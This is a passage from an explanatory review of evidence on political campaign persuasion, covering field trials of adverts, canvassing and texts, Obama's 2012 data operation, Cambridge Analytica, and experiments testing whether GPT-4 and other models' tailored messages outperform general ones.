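The voter file showed no overall change in turnout (an estimate of −0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17). Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant. The adverts may have reduced some Trump voters' support for him, or they may only have changed how keen each side was to vote.

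The programme cost $4.46 per person, according to *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. If Acronym spent that amount on each Biden leaner, it spent about $1,100 for each extra voter in that group. Some of those extra voters would have chosen Trump, since the group's scores implied that about a third of its members preferred him.

Aggarwal and colleagues could not measure vote choice, which the programme was meant to change. Hundreds of adverts might have moved some people from Trump to Biden without changing how many of them voted. The trial is therefore good evidence that a large online campaign has little effect on turnout, but weak evidence about persuasion.

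Unlike the first, the second large trial included a question about vote choice, and it removed adverts instead of adding them. For *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) worked with Meta, which owns both platforms. For the six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta replaced the political adverts in randomly chosen participants' feeds with other adverts. The study had 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Facebook participants who kept their political adverts saw an average of 23 a week.

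Removing the adverts had no detectable effect on what people knew about politics, how they felt about the candidates, whether they trusted the election or whether they voted. One reason may be that only 26% of the presidential adverts on Facebook tried to persuade people, while 46% asked for donations. Democrats and Republicans mostly saw their own party's adverts, and undecided voters saw fewer political adverts than people who had made up their minds.

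The trial detected no effect on votes for president, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. Seeing the adverts raised the lead of a user's own party by an estimated 2 votes per 100 users (interval −0.2 to 4.2), counting a person who switches sides as two votes. That is about 14 votes per $1,000 of spending (interval −1 to 30). Allcott and colleagues compare this with an estimate for television of $170 a vote, or about six votes per $1,000. The data are therefore consistent both with adverts having no effect and with adverts winning votes more cheaply than television does.

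One group in the trial bears directly on microtargeting, because Meta removed only the adverts that campaigns had aimed using their own data, such as uploaded lists of voters or records of who had visited a website. Trump did better in this group by 2.7 votes per 100 people. The researchers think this was more likely due to chance than to the loss of targeted adverts that had been helping Biden. The difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes they had tested, and removing every political advert produced no such shift.

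Averages can still hide effects on particular people. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues that research on digital platforms focuses on average effects and neglects the groups that campaigns target. This objection is stronger against a trial that covers users of every kind than against the work of Kalla and Broockman or Aggarwal and colleagues, whose trials studied people that campaigns had chosen to contact.

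### How small effects add up

Television is the biggest gap in the field evidence. The meta-analysis contains only two estimates for television adverts in the last two months of a general election, and neither is precise enough to rule out an effect of 1 point. Candidates won't withhold television adverts from half a state to create a comparison group, so researchers mostly have to compare places that happened to receive different amounts of advertising.

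John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw made such comparisons across many elections. They found that the effect per person is small, but that a large volume of adverts can decide a close race, mainly through persuasion rather than higher turnout. The New Republic's *Do political ads even work* quotes them conceding "significant limitations to what we know". Without randomization, other differences between the places can distort the result.

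Vavreck was also one of the researchers behind the 59 experiments, and the two findings are compatible. If five million people vote in a state, a change of 0.1 points is 5,000 votes, and no survey could detect it. Kalla and Broockman also allow that in their own results, many contacts with tiny effects could add up to something that matters. They suggest a party could test this by randomly choosing which districts get a full campaign.

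Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, suspect that experiments instead probably exaggerate what a campaign achieves, because they isolate one message from the noise of a real election, often at a time when people are not thinking of themselves as partisans. The two criticisms concern different quantities. One more advert may have less effect in October than it did in a survey, even though a thousand adverts together may have more effect than any single trial could show.

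### Getting supporters to vote

The evidence that contact adds up is better for turnout. *Aggregate Effects of Large-Scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout*, by Enos and Fowler, gives average effects from more than 200 trials: a visit from a canvasser raises turnout by 1.0 percentage point, a piece of mail by 0.7 and a phone call by 0.4. To measure the effect of a whole campaign, Enos and Fowler used television markets that cross state borders. People in the Denver market see the same adverts and news whether they live in Colorado, where both sides campaigned hard in 2012, or in Wyoming, which both ignored. Any difference in turnout between the two groups should therefore come mainly from calls, letters and visits.

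By this method, the two presidential campaigns together raised turnout by 7 to 8 percentage points in the most heavily targeted states. Adding up the average effects of single contacts gives a similar figure. In Nevada, Mitt Romney's campaign attempted about five phone calls, 0.7 pieces of mail and half a visit per eligible voter. Together, these would add 3 points to turnout, or 6 if Obama's campaign did as much. The study was not a randomized trial, and people in battleground states may have had other reasons to vote, though the researchers found no difference in political interest before the campaign began.

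Text messages are much cheaper than visits and have a smaller effect. Katherine Haenschen and colleagues worked with Vote.org, a non-partisan group that encourages voting, on a trial with about 7.1 million people during the 2018 midterm elections. Texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, according to Northeastern Global News's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026). The researchers measured turnout using the voter file.

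The texts also varied in wording. They raised turnout when they named Election Day and appealed to the social side of voting, for instance by pointing out that voting records are public. Messages that only urged people to vote early led people who would have voted anyway to vote sooner. One good text can go to millions of people, so using AI to write texts more cheaply would save almost nothing.

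Better wording has made a large difference to turnout before. Kalla and Broockman write in the politics site Good Authority that standard calls and letters once raised turnout by about 0.2 percentage points on average, while versions that used psychological appeals to social pressure or gratitude raised it by about 2 points. Campaigns found this gain by testing new ideas, but they have not yet found a comparable one in persuading voters near a general election.

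### What a low baseline means for AI

Suppose the invented candidate's canvassers only match the average effect of personal contact near a general election, 0.58 points. Her $45,000 still pays for 3,000 conversations, but she gains 17 votes at about $2,600 each. At the top of the confidence interval, 1.66 points, she gains 50 votes at $900 each. An AI that made every conversation twice as persuasive would gain her between 17 and 50 more votes. If the AI were no more persuasive than the canvassers but cut the cost per person reached from $15 to $3, she could reach 15,000 people and gain 87 votes instead of 17, provided they were all willing to talk to it.

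These gains are small, though they could still decide a very close race. Because they are small, even a modest effect from AI would be a large relative improvement. If a chatbot could move people by 3 points in the last weeks of a campaign, and the effect lasted, it would be several times as persuasive as a canvasser. None of the 49 studies tested a chatbot, so they don't rule this out.

The campaign experiments give reason to doubt that chatbots would change votes. Canvassers can answer a voter's questions, as a chatbot would, yet they had almost no measurable effect near election day. If voters don't change their minds because they have heard the arguments and know which party they prefer, a chatbot will have the same difficulty persuading them. It would need to supply information that canvassers lack and that voters have not already had from the news.

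Such information is easier to find in a primary, a ballot measure or a local race without party labels. Campaign contact already has its largest effects in these races, so the same percentage improvement would yield more votes. Small campaigns of this kind also have less money for writers and analysts, so cheap drafting is more valuable to them. A national average for general elections would not include this part of the danger.

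Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, where two parties dominate and most voters have long supported one of them. Allcott and colleagues list results from other countries in votes gained per 1,000 adverts shown. The estimate from a trial in Berlin's 2016 state election was about 0.9, close to the figures from American studies. The estimate for Facebook adverts with information about local government performance in Mexico was about 23. Both estimates are too uncertain to rule out zero, but the Mexican one fits the quasi-Bayesian account, which predicts larger effects when adverts contain information that is new to voters. The American average is probably too low a baseline for places where voters know less about the candidates or have weaker ties to a party.

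## What earlier data-driven campaigns achieved

Microtargeting's reputation comes mainly from two operations, Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign and Cambridge Analytica. Obama's campaign ran a large experiment on persuasion, but the experiment measured the effect of phone calls, not how many votes the campaign gained by using data. Nobody has measured how Cambridge Analytica's work affected votes.

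### Obama's 2012 campaign

When Jim Messina became Obama's campaign manager in January 2011, he told his recruits to base decisions on measurable data, according to MIT Technology Review's *How Obama Wrangled Data to Win His Second Term* (2012). After the victory, there were admiring accounts of the data operation and rumours that it had monitored which voters watched pornography. The data team rejected both in a memo, *The role of Data on the Obama Re‐Elect* (2012). The team wrote that nobody could "turn a turd into a victor using some brains in a back room" and that Obama won because he was the better candidate.

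Campaigns mostly used data to decide whom to contact. *Political Campaigns and Big Data* describes Ohio records kept by Catalist, a company that supplies voter data to progressive groups. In 2004, Catalist's clients concentrated on likely Democrats, including many who were certain to vote and many who almost never did. By 2008, they had shifted to Democrats who might stay at home and regular voters with middling scores for predicted Democratic support. The 2012 records, which leave out Obama's own campaign, show much the same pattern.

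Data also lowered the cost of reaching each person with the same television advert. Pacific Standard's *Obama's Not-So-Big Data* describes the Obama campaign's "Optimizer", which identified the programmes that the campaign's target voters tended to watch. The campaign could then buy time on small cable channels with low advertising rates.

The campaign also ran what was then the largest field experiment by a political campaign on whether volunteers' phone calls persuade voters. According to Nickerson (2025), in *Persuasion and Persistence*, the campaign paired similar voters across 19 states early in 2012 and randomly chose one of each pair to get a call from a volunteer. Volunteers tried about 350,000 numbers and completed 16% of the calls. A few days later, call centres that had not been told about the experiment surveyed people from both groups. Among respondents who chose between Obama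 and Mitt Romney, his eventual opponent, those assigned a call were 2.1 percentage points more likely to choose Obama. Only 38% of the respondents assigned a call had actually spoken to a volunteer, so Nickerson puts the effect on those reached at 5.3 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

Nickerson also estimates that about 80% of the effect remained six to ten weeks later, while a survey in June found no effect. Both follow-up estimates have margins of error of about 8 points, so they give little indication of how quickly the effect faded. The calls took place during the Republican primaries, nine months before the election. He accepts that the people they persuaded may have returned to their usual party by November, and that the trial therefore does not refute doubts that campaigns persuade anyone.

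The campaign used the results to build a persuasion score, which guided its television, online and doorstep targeting. Analysts checked the score by looking at whether people with high scores were more likely to tell pollsters they were undecided. They were, but a phone call may still not sway an undecided voter. The check also cannot measure how many more votes the campaign won with the score than it would have with a simpler list.

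Nickerson and Rogers had earlier used invented numbers to estimate how many votes a good score might add. Suppose contact moves the average voter by 2 points in a state with 8.5 million voters, and the most responsive fifth move three times as much. A campaign that can contact a fifth of the state would win 102,000 votes by choosing that group, compared with 34,000 by choosing at random. If contact moved the average voter by only 0.58 points, the average for personal contact near a general election, the campaign would win about 30,000 votes with the score and 10,000 without it. The score would still triple the votes won through contact, but the gain would fall from 68,000 to about 20,000. The relative gain also shrinks as a campaign's budget grows, because a campaign that can contact nearly everyone has less need to choose.

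Obama's analysts could not have counted on a score that good. Nickerson and Rogers themselves call the threefold difference generous. They concluded that data had not transformed campaigns the way television did in the 1960s, though it could decide a close race.

### Cambridge Analytica

SCL, a British group of companies, traded mostly as Cambridge Analytica. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, began investigating the political use of personal data in 2017 and seized the group's computers. Its final letter to Parliament, ICO (2020), gives the most detailed account of what the group had and did.

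The Facebook data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, who had built a personality quiz app. About 300,000 people used the app, which also collected data about their Facebook friends. Facebook estimated that the app collected data on up to 87 million people. Kogan could predict the personalities of friends who had never taken the quiz by comparing quiz results with the pages people had liked. SCL paid for data on about 30 million American voters and matched it by name, date of birth and location with the voter files and consumer data it had bought elsewhere.

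The company claimed in its marketing to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. In 2015, SCL's largest files held about 50 items from voter records and 500 from consumer data on each of 160 million people. Another held 3,000 items on each of 100 million. The personality data covered 30 million people, with ten items on each.

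SCL used this data to predict people's party loyalties, personalities and other traits, and grouped similar people so that clients could aim adverts at them. It also commissioned software to help campaigns organize canvassing by door, phone and email. The ICO found that SCL's analysts had mostly downloaded free, widely used machine-learning tools and tried different settings to see which worked best. It found no secret technology behind the predictions. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the predictions and worried about the gap between what the company said publicly and what it actually did.

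The regulator suspected that Kogan's data had helped to target adverts in the 2016 presidential election, but could not establish which of the data, if any, was used in any particular part of a campaign. It found that SCL's only involvement in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union was some early work with data from the UK Independence Party. The data Kogan gave SCL was about American voters, so it could not have been used in the referendum.

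To estimate an effect on votes, researchers would need to know who received the adverts and compare them with a similar group who did not, preferably chosen at random. No such comparison is public. The regulator did not need one, because it was investigating breaches of data protection law. Trump's victory does not show that the adverts worked, because everything else in the campaign affected the result too. In 2018 the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, conceded that "we may never know" whether the use of personal data had influenced people's votes without their knowledge (Society for Computers and Law, *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics*, 2018).

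The company's reputation for changing elections rests largely on its own sales claims, which some of its staff did not believe. Without a measurement, though, we cannot conclude that it had no effect. The violation of privacy is much better documented, and it was a violation whether or not the adverts worked.

### Adverts matched to personality

The best-known evidence that Cambridge Analytica's approach could work came from adverts for consumer products. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Sandra Matz and three colleagues reported three experiments on Facebook. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers targeted people who had liked pages popular with, for example, extraverts. In one experiment, an online beauty shop showed women an advert written for extraverts or one written for introverts. Across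 the experiments, adverts that matched their audience's personality attracted up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than adverts that did not.

These percentages apply to very small numbers. The beauty adverts reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. Like Simchon and colleagues' study, the beauty experiment compared matched adverts with mismatched ones, not with the best single advert.

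Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (2018). For each advert, Facebook's software picks the users in the chosen audience who it predicts are most likely to respond, instead of choosing at random. Two adverts aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different people, and a difference in purchases may reflect who saw each advert rather than how well it matched them. Matz and her colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results. Without random assignment, though, the size of any benefit from matching remains uncertain, and the experiments do not show that it would carry over from buying cosmetics to choosing a president.

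### What campaigns know about voters

Tailoring also depends on knowing who the voter is. In *Hacking the Electorate* (2015), the political scientist Eitan Hersh argued that campaigns deal with "perceived voters", whom they see mainly through public records. Many states record which party a voter has registered with, and a few, mostly in the South, record race. Elsewhere campaigns have to guess from details like a person's name and neighbourhood, and they often guess wrong.

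Working America found in North Carolina that Black and white voters reacted in opposite ways to the same leaflet. This result was useful because the state's voter file records race. Canvassers would have found it much harder to act on in a state that does not record it. Gaps in the data also affect who hears from campaigns at all. Dobber (2020), in *Data & Democracy*, cites research by Kyle Endres and Kristin Kelly which found that campaigns using predictive scores were much more likely to ignore young people.

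Sending a tailored message to the wrong person can do more harm than sending none. Dobber reports that Hersh and Brian Schaffner found that people punish a politician who sends them a message meant for a group they do not belong to. Suppose a tailored leaflet gains 4 points of support among people the campaign has classified correctly and loses 2 points among the rest, while a general leaflet gains 2.5 points with everyone. If the campaign classifies 75% of people correctly, the tailored leaflet also gains 2.5 points overall (0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 2). At lower accuracy, the general leaflet gains more support. A language model could increase the 4-point gain by writing the tailored leaflet better, but better writing will not help if the campaign is wrong about the recipient's religion or political views.

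A conversation could avoid some of these mistakes, since a canvasser or chatbot can ask people what they care about. Working America's doorstep script already included that question, but it had almost no average effect near the 2016 election.

### Field tests of tailored contact

Few field experiments have tested messages tailored to individual voters. Endres studied voters who agreed with the opposing party on some issue. According to Dobber's summary, Republican messages about such issues increased these Democrats' support for the Republican candidate and reduced their support for the Democratic one. The Oregon abortion letter similarly went only to voters who agreed with its sender on the issue, having said in a survey that they supported abortion rights.

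Evidence on turnout is even more limited. Dobber also reports that Katherine Haenschen and Jay Jennings found that microtargeted online adverts raised turnout only among young voters in competitive districts.

Dobber's own trial, run from the University of Amsterdam, was the first in Europe. Before the 2018 municipal election in the Dutch city of Utrecht, which 16 parties contested, he and his assistants asked people at home which local issues mattered most to them. A few days before the vote, they sent some of these people a card that looked like campaign material from the Labour party (PvdA). Each card covered the issue the recipient cared about most, such as housing or crime, and the researchers addressed every envelope by hand.

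After the election, people who had been sent a card rated their likelihood of voting for the party about 1 point higher on a ten-point scale than the control group did (interval 0.3 to 1.9). But only seven of the 51 people sent a card said they had voted for it, compared with six of the 35 in the control group. With only 86 people completing the study and so many parties to choose from, the trial could not have detected a realistic effect on votes.

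The control group received no card, so even if the cards made people more favourable to Labour, the trial cannot show whether tailoring was the reason. A general Labour card might have worked as well. Only 29% of those sent a card remembered seeing it. Those who did were the most favourable to the party, which Dobber takes as a sign that the average understates the card's effect. But people who already like a party may be more likely to notice and remember its mail.

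The trial shows that tailoring can be laborious. The researchers wrote to 1,550 people to recruit 124, and about a third of those dropped out before the second survey. They also tried and failed to deliver adverts to chosen participants through Facebook. As with the Oregon letter, AI could take over the writing, but that was a small part of the work.

### Finding persuadable voters

In 2016, Working America used early trials of its canvassing to decide whom to visit later, adding voters like those it had persuaded and dropping those who had reacted badly. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state's presidential race, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. In another state's Senate race, it gained 9.3 votes per 100 conversations.

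The first state was probably Ohio, where the retargeted canvass raised support for Hillary Clinton by an estimated 2.75 points. The 5.6 figure is about twice that, apparently because a voter who switches sides counts as two votes. At $15 a conversation, the hypothetical candidate would pay about $540 for each vote added to her total, compared with $2,600 if her conversations had the average effect of personal contact. If retargeting always worked this well, it would help her more than making her script twice as persuasive.

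The evidence that it does is weak. The estimate comes from comparing how canvassed and uncanvassed voters changed over time, not from a randomized trial, and its interval runs from 0.3 to 5.2 points. The same canvass had no detectable effect on Ohio's Senate race, and retargeted visits in North Carolina had none on the state's presidential or Senate race. The average of all four estimates is about 0.9 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

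Working America ran 57 randomized trials in 2018 and says its canvassing added around 8 votes per 100 conversations in the most competitive elections, far above the average that Kalla and Broockman found for general elections. The difference may reflect better targeting, but the figure is the organization's own and covers only some of the races.

In Good Authority, Kalla and Broockman estimate that the changes in targeting in 2016 produced many thousands of votes, which would have cost many millions of dollars to win by other means. They add that new research methods had already made such experiments much cheaper. AI might help analyse the results, but ordinary machine-learning software can already search for responsive groups. Most of the money goes on sending out canvassers and persuading enough voters to answer surveys.

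### Testing adverts before buying airtime

Campaigns also have good reason to use experiments to choose their messages, because their own judgment of what will persuade people is poor. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman and colleagues tested 172 messages about 21 issues in survey experiments and asked people who work in politics to predict the effects. The professionals did barely better than chance, and not meaningfully better than members of the public.

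Many campaigns therefore pay for tests. Nickerson cites work by Luke Hewitt and colleagues, who found that presidential adverts moved vote choice by an average of 0.85 points in online trials. The trials came from Swayable, a company that dozens of Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns hired in 2018 and 2020. Participants watched either a campaign advert or an unrelated public service video, then said how they would vote. The company gave the researchers its complete archive of 146 experiments, so campaigns could not withhold unfavourable results.

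Adverts moved vote choice by an average of 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The standard deviation of the adverts' true effects was about half the average, so adverts were commonly 50% more or less effective than a typical one. The researchers checked 617 adverts for features such as negative tone, new facts and the type of person speaking, but found none that reliably predicted which adverts would work best. Features that seemed to work in one election often failed in the next.

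They then simulated the value of testing for a Senate campaign, assuming that every $200 spent on television adverts wins one vote. The best plan was to spend 10% to 13% of the media budget on making and testing adverts. A campaign with $1 million would win 5,000 votes without testing. If it spent $120,000 on tests and found an advert 50% better than average, the remaining $880,000 would win 6,600. Rich campaigns gained the most because they could afford larger tests and had more airtime in which to use the winning advert.

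The simulation assumes that if one advert does better than another in a survey, it will do better on television by the same proportion. Nobody has tested this assumption properly, because doing so would require field trials of many adverts at once. If it is roughly true, testing adverts in surveys is among the most valuable uses of data in campaigning, and it requires no information about individual voters.

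Competent campaigns already test their adverts. Swayable tested adverts for the Democratic side in 20 of the 36 most competitive House races in 2022, and in all the most competitive Senate races in 2020 and 2022. The best method without AI is therefore to use tested adverts.

AI could improve on that by supplying more adverts to test. If effects follow a bell curve with the spread found in Swayable's archive, the best of five adverts will be about 60% more persuasive than the average, and the best of 50 about 115% more. A campaign that could identify the best of 50 would win about a third more votes from the same airtime than one that could identify the best of five. This assumes that the AI's adverts differ as much as the campaigns' adverts did, and 50 variations on one script probably would not.

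The campaign would also have to test its adverts to find the best one. In a simple trial with a yes-or-no question and evenly divided voters, it would need about 77,000 people per advert to distinguish a half-point difference between two adverts from chance. Asking people about their views beforehand reduces that number considerably. A smaller test can still help, since the advert that scores highest will on average be better than one picked at random. But if the campaign spreads the same number of participants over 50 adverts instead of five, the top advert is more likely to have scored highest by chance.

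AI would cut this cost substantially only if it could predict people's reactions well enough to replace some of the test participants. Until then, cheap drafts are most useful to campaigns that can already pay for large tests. If the invented candidate spent $5,000 of her $45,000 on testing scripts, she could afford fewer conversations, so the winning script would have to be 12.5% more persuasive than the one she would otherwise have used just to make up the difference.

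## Does a tailored message beat one good message?

Tailoring wins extra votes only if it does better than the tested general advert that a competent campaign already has. Researchers have tried two ways of matching messages to people. Some had software choose among finished adverts, using records of how other people had reacted to each one. Others gave a language model a few facts about each person and had it write a new message. The first method has produced the best result so far, and it doesn't require a language model.

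### Choosing among finished adverts

Ben Tappin, David Rand and three colleagues ran the most informative trial of this kind in 2022 and published it in 2023. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes the design. The researchers made video adverts for the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and for universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. In the first phase, they showed more than 23,000 people, at random, either basic information about a policy or one of the adverts. They then trained a machine-learning model on the results to predict which advert would best persuade which kind of person.

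In the second phase, they randomly divided more than 5,000 people into four groups. One group got only the basic information, one saw a random advert, one saw the advert that had done best in the first phase, and one saw whichever advert the model picked for people like them. This trial is especially useful because it allows a direct comparison between tailored adverts and the best single advert.

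The adverts the model chose changed support for the policies about 70% more than the best single advert did. If the best advert had moved people by 3 points, matched adverts would have moved them by about 5. But the gain came mainly from the immigration bill, with little sign of any for basic income. Matching helped less in a further experiment, where the researchers used the same method to decide which policy to raise with each person.

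The researchers also varied how much information about people the model was given. *Political micro targeting peril or fizzer*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, lists age, gender and party among the traits, and MIT News adds ideology and moral values. Using several traits worked no better than using one. A single trait like party, which many American voter files already record, may therefore provide most of the benefit.

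Part of the reason may be that every extra trait leaves fewer people in each group to learn from. Suppose a campaign tests ten adverts on 10,000 people, with 1,000 people seeing each. On a yes-or-no question, chance alone can shift each advert's result by about 3 points either way. If the campaign splits the results by three party groups, about 330 people in each group see each advert, and the margin grows to 5 points. Splitting by gender and three age bands as well leaves about 56 people per group for each advert and a margin of 13 points, several times the effect of a typical advert. Software can pool information from similar groups, which slows the loss of accuracy but doesn't stop it.

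The first phase of testing also costs money. If half of the 23,000 people were needed for each policy, and each response cost a dollar, testing would use about a quarter of the invented candidate's $45,000. Her matched adverts would then have to be about 34% more persuasive than the one she would otherwise have shown everyone to make up for the lost spending. A 70% gain would cover this, but a gain of 10% or 20% would not. Rand notes that campaigns also rarely find out how anybody voted, whereas an online shop can see whether an advert led to a sale and keep improving its choices.

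Jacobs-Harukawa ran a similar experiment on 28 October 2020, six days before the presidential election, with five real Trump adverts attacking Joe Biden. The first 1,416 participants saw one of the five at random. Jacobs-Harukawa then used their answers to train a model to predict how people would react to each advert, based on nine traits including age, race, income and interest in the news. Less than an hour later, the next 845 participants began seeing the advert that the model predicted would do Biden the most damage.

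Among people who supported neither party and had not yet voted, matching raised dislike of Biden by 8.7 percentage points and lowered the intention to vote for him by 7.1 points. Matching had no significant effect on Democrats, Republicans or participants as a whole. Biden won Arizona by 0.3 points, and unaligned voters make up 35% of the electorate there. An effect of this size would have changed the state's result if it had lasted and every unaligned voter had watched the adverts.

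These figures probably overstate what a campaign would gain. The study compared tailored adverts with a random advert, not the best one. Jacobs-Harukawa had also picked adverts that appealed to different audiences and were unlikely to outperform one another, which is when matching helps most. The group that showed an effect had only 586 people, and only two of the nine effects tested (three outcomes for each of three groups of voters) were statistically significant. The effect on voting intention was no longer significant under a different statistical model. When the analysis included unaligned people who had already voted, the effect on dislike fell to 5.4 points.

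Coppock and colleagues found that campaign adverts affected different kinds of voters in much the same way. Jacobs-Harukawa suggests that they missed differences because they did not look at combinations of many traits. Tappin and colleagues, with far more data, found no benefit from using more than one trait, which makes this explanation less likely.

### Having GPT-4 write for each reader

Hackenburg and Margetts skipped the first phase of testing and relied on what GPT-4 had already learned about people. In July 2023, 8,587 Americans answered questions about ten traits, including their age, occupation, religion and party. Software put some of each person's answers into a prompt, and GPT-4 immediately wrote that person an argument of about 200 words. Each argument either opposed stronger digital privacy rights or supported NATO, renewable energy or sanctions on China.

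Most participants read a message tailored to between one and nine of their traits. Others read a general message that GPT-4 wrote without personal data, a message tailored to traits they did not have, or nothing. Everyone then answered five questions about the issue. The table shows the increase in support, in percentage points, compared with people who read nothing.

| Issue | General message | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to the wrong traits |
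|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| China sanctions | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the general ones, though the difference could be due to chance. The p-value of 0.226 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 3.6 points worse to 0.9 points better. If GPT-4's tailoring helped on these issues, it probably added no more than about a seventh to the effect of the general message. On China sanctions and NATO, the tailored messages did significantly worse.

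Giving GPT-4 more information did not help much either. Each extra trait raised the effect by 0.13 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Messages based on nine traits did no better than messages based on one, as Tappin and colleagues had found with finished adverts. People aged 46 or over responded more to tailored messages than younger people did. But the researchers also compared people by gender, education, party, political engagement and religion and found no differences, so the age result may be a fluke.

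These participants had reported their own traits, but campaigns often have to guess them. If a quarter of voters received messages written for someone else, the average effect would fall from 4.83 points to about 4.4.

GPT-4 may not have tailored the messages much. Hackenburg and Margetts asked participants who would find the message they had read most persuasive. Readers of a tailored message were only 4.3 points more likely than readers of the general one to choose someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. The researchers had told GPT-4 not to mention the reader's traits openly, because people tend to dislike messages obviously aimed at them. In their reply to Teeny and Matz, they agree that weak tailoring could explain the result and say they expect future experiments to find some advantage from personalization.

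Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also compared tailored and general messages from GPT-4 in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They ran two survey experiments in May 2024, one about immigration and one about the role of teachers' personal political views in the classroom, each with a little over 1,800 Americans. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's position. Some participants read a general argument, some read one written for a person with their background and beliefs, and others had a short conversation with the model. Participants answered three questions about the issue before and after.

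Argyle and colleagues found no clear difference between the tailored and general messages, though they had predicted that the tailored one would do better. Both moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The results were similar when participants said how willing they would be to vote for a candidate who took the position GPT-4 had argued for. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more. If the general message moved people by 3 points, they could have missed an improvement of up to 50% from tailoring. This makes their result weaker evidence against tailoring than Hackenburg and Margetts's, whose confidence interval leaves less room for a benefit.

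Argyle and colleagues also had a related model, GPT-4o, summarize each message's main argument in a sentence, then used software to compare the summaries' meanings. The tailored and general messages made largely the same main arguments, so GPT-4 seems to have tailored mostly how it presented them. If people differ mainly in which arguments they find convincing, changing the presentation would do little to make a message more persuasive.

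*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) also found that tailoring brought only limited gains on average when GPT-4 adopted a persona that matched the audience. It found GPT-4's political messages about as persuasive as those of campaign professionals. A campaign could therefore replace some of its writers with such a model yet gain little from the personal data it holds.

### Matching messages to personality

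Psychologists have reported more success tailoring messages to personality. In seven small experiments with 1,788 people, Matz and colleagues found that messages personalized by ChatGPT were more influential than messages that weren't personalized, for both consumer products and political appeals. In the first experiment, GPT-3, an older model, wrote pairs of iPhone adverts for opposite personalities, such as "extraverted and enthusiastic" people and "reserved and quiet" people. The 120 participants saw both adverts in each pair and rated which was more effective, then filled in a personality questionnaire.

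People who were one standard deviation more extraverted had a 0.40 standard deviation stronger preference for the advert aimed at extraverts. The effect was 0.36 for openness to experience and 0.29 for conscientiousness, with no reliable effect for agreeableness. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 471 people, the effects shrank to 0.29 for extraversion, 0.16 for openness and 0.20 for conscientiousness. These are still large for this field, but they measure which of two adverts a person prefers when seeing them side by side, and a voter may prefer one leaflet without being persuaded by either.

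Simchon and colleagues used political adverts and larger samples. In their first two studies, 440 and then 804 British participants rated the persuasiveness of ten real Facebook adverts on a five-point scale. Ratings fell by 0.07 or 0.08 points for each standard deviation of difference between an advert's openness score and the reader's. The researchers then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite the adverts for people high in openness and for people low in it. Ratings fell by 0.03 points per standard deviation with ChatGPT's adverts and by 0.01 with GPT-3's, though the GPT-3 result was not quite statistically significant.

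The effect may have dropped from 0.08 with the real adverts to 0.03 with the ChatGPT versions because the real adverts covered different subjects. People who are high in openness tend to lean left, so part of the apparent personality match may have been agreement with the advert's politics. ChatGPT rewrote the same advert in two styles, which kept the subject the same. The AI versions may also have differed less from each other than real adverts do.

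Tailoring can work even when people are told about it. In their second experiment, Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the adverts for particular personalities, and this made no detectable difference to the results. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on political adverts in three studies. Adverts matched to people's personalities kept an advantage even when a warning appeared. These findings weaken the sceptics' objection that voters resent messages that fit them too closely. But a notice in a survey may bother people less than discovering that a party has been collecting information about them.

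Simchon and colleagues also cite a systematic review in which the average correlation between matching a message to its audience and persuasion was 0.17, which means that matching accounts for about 3% of the variation in how persuaded people are. Matching probably does have a real effect, but a campaign needs to know whether it beats the best message it could send to everyone.

### Why the results differ

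The studies used different comparisons and different measures, as the table shows.

| Study | Compared with | Measure | Result of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | The best single advert in an earlier test | Support for a policy | About 70% more effect, mainly on one policy |
| Jacobs-Harukawa | A random advert out of five | Dislike of Biden; intention to vote for him | 8.7 and 7.1 points against Biden among unaligned voters; no significant effect overall |
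| Hackenburg and Margetts | GPT-4's general message | Support for a policy | 1.4 points less effect, not significant |
| Argyle and colleagues | GPT-4's general message | Support for a policy | No clear difference |
| Simchon and colleagues | Adverts that fit the reader less well | Rated persuasiveness, 1 to 5 | 0.01 to 0.08 points per SD of fit |
| Matz and colleagues, first two experiments | An advert for the opposite personality | Preference between two adverts | 0.16 to 0.40 SD on three of four traits |

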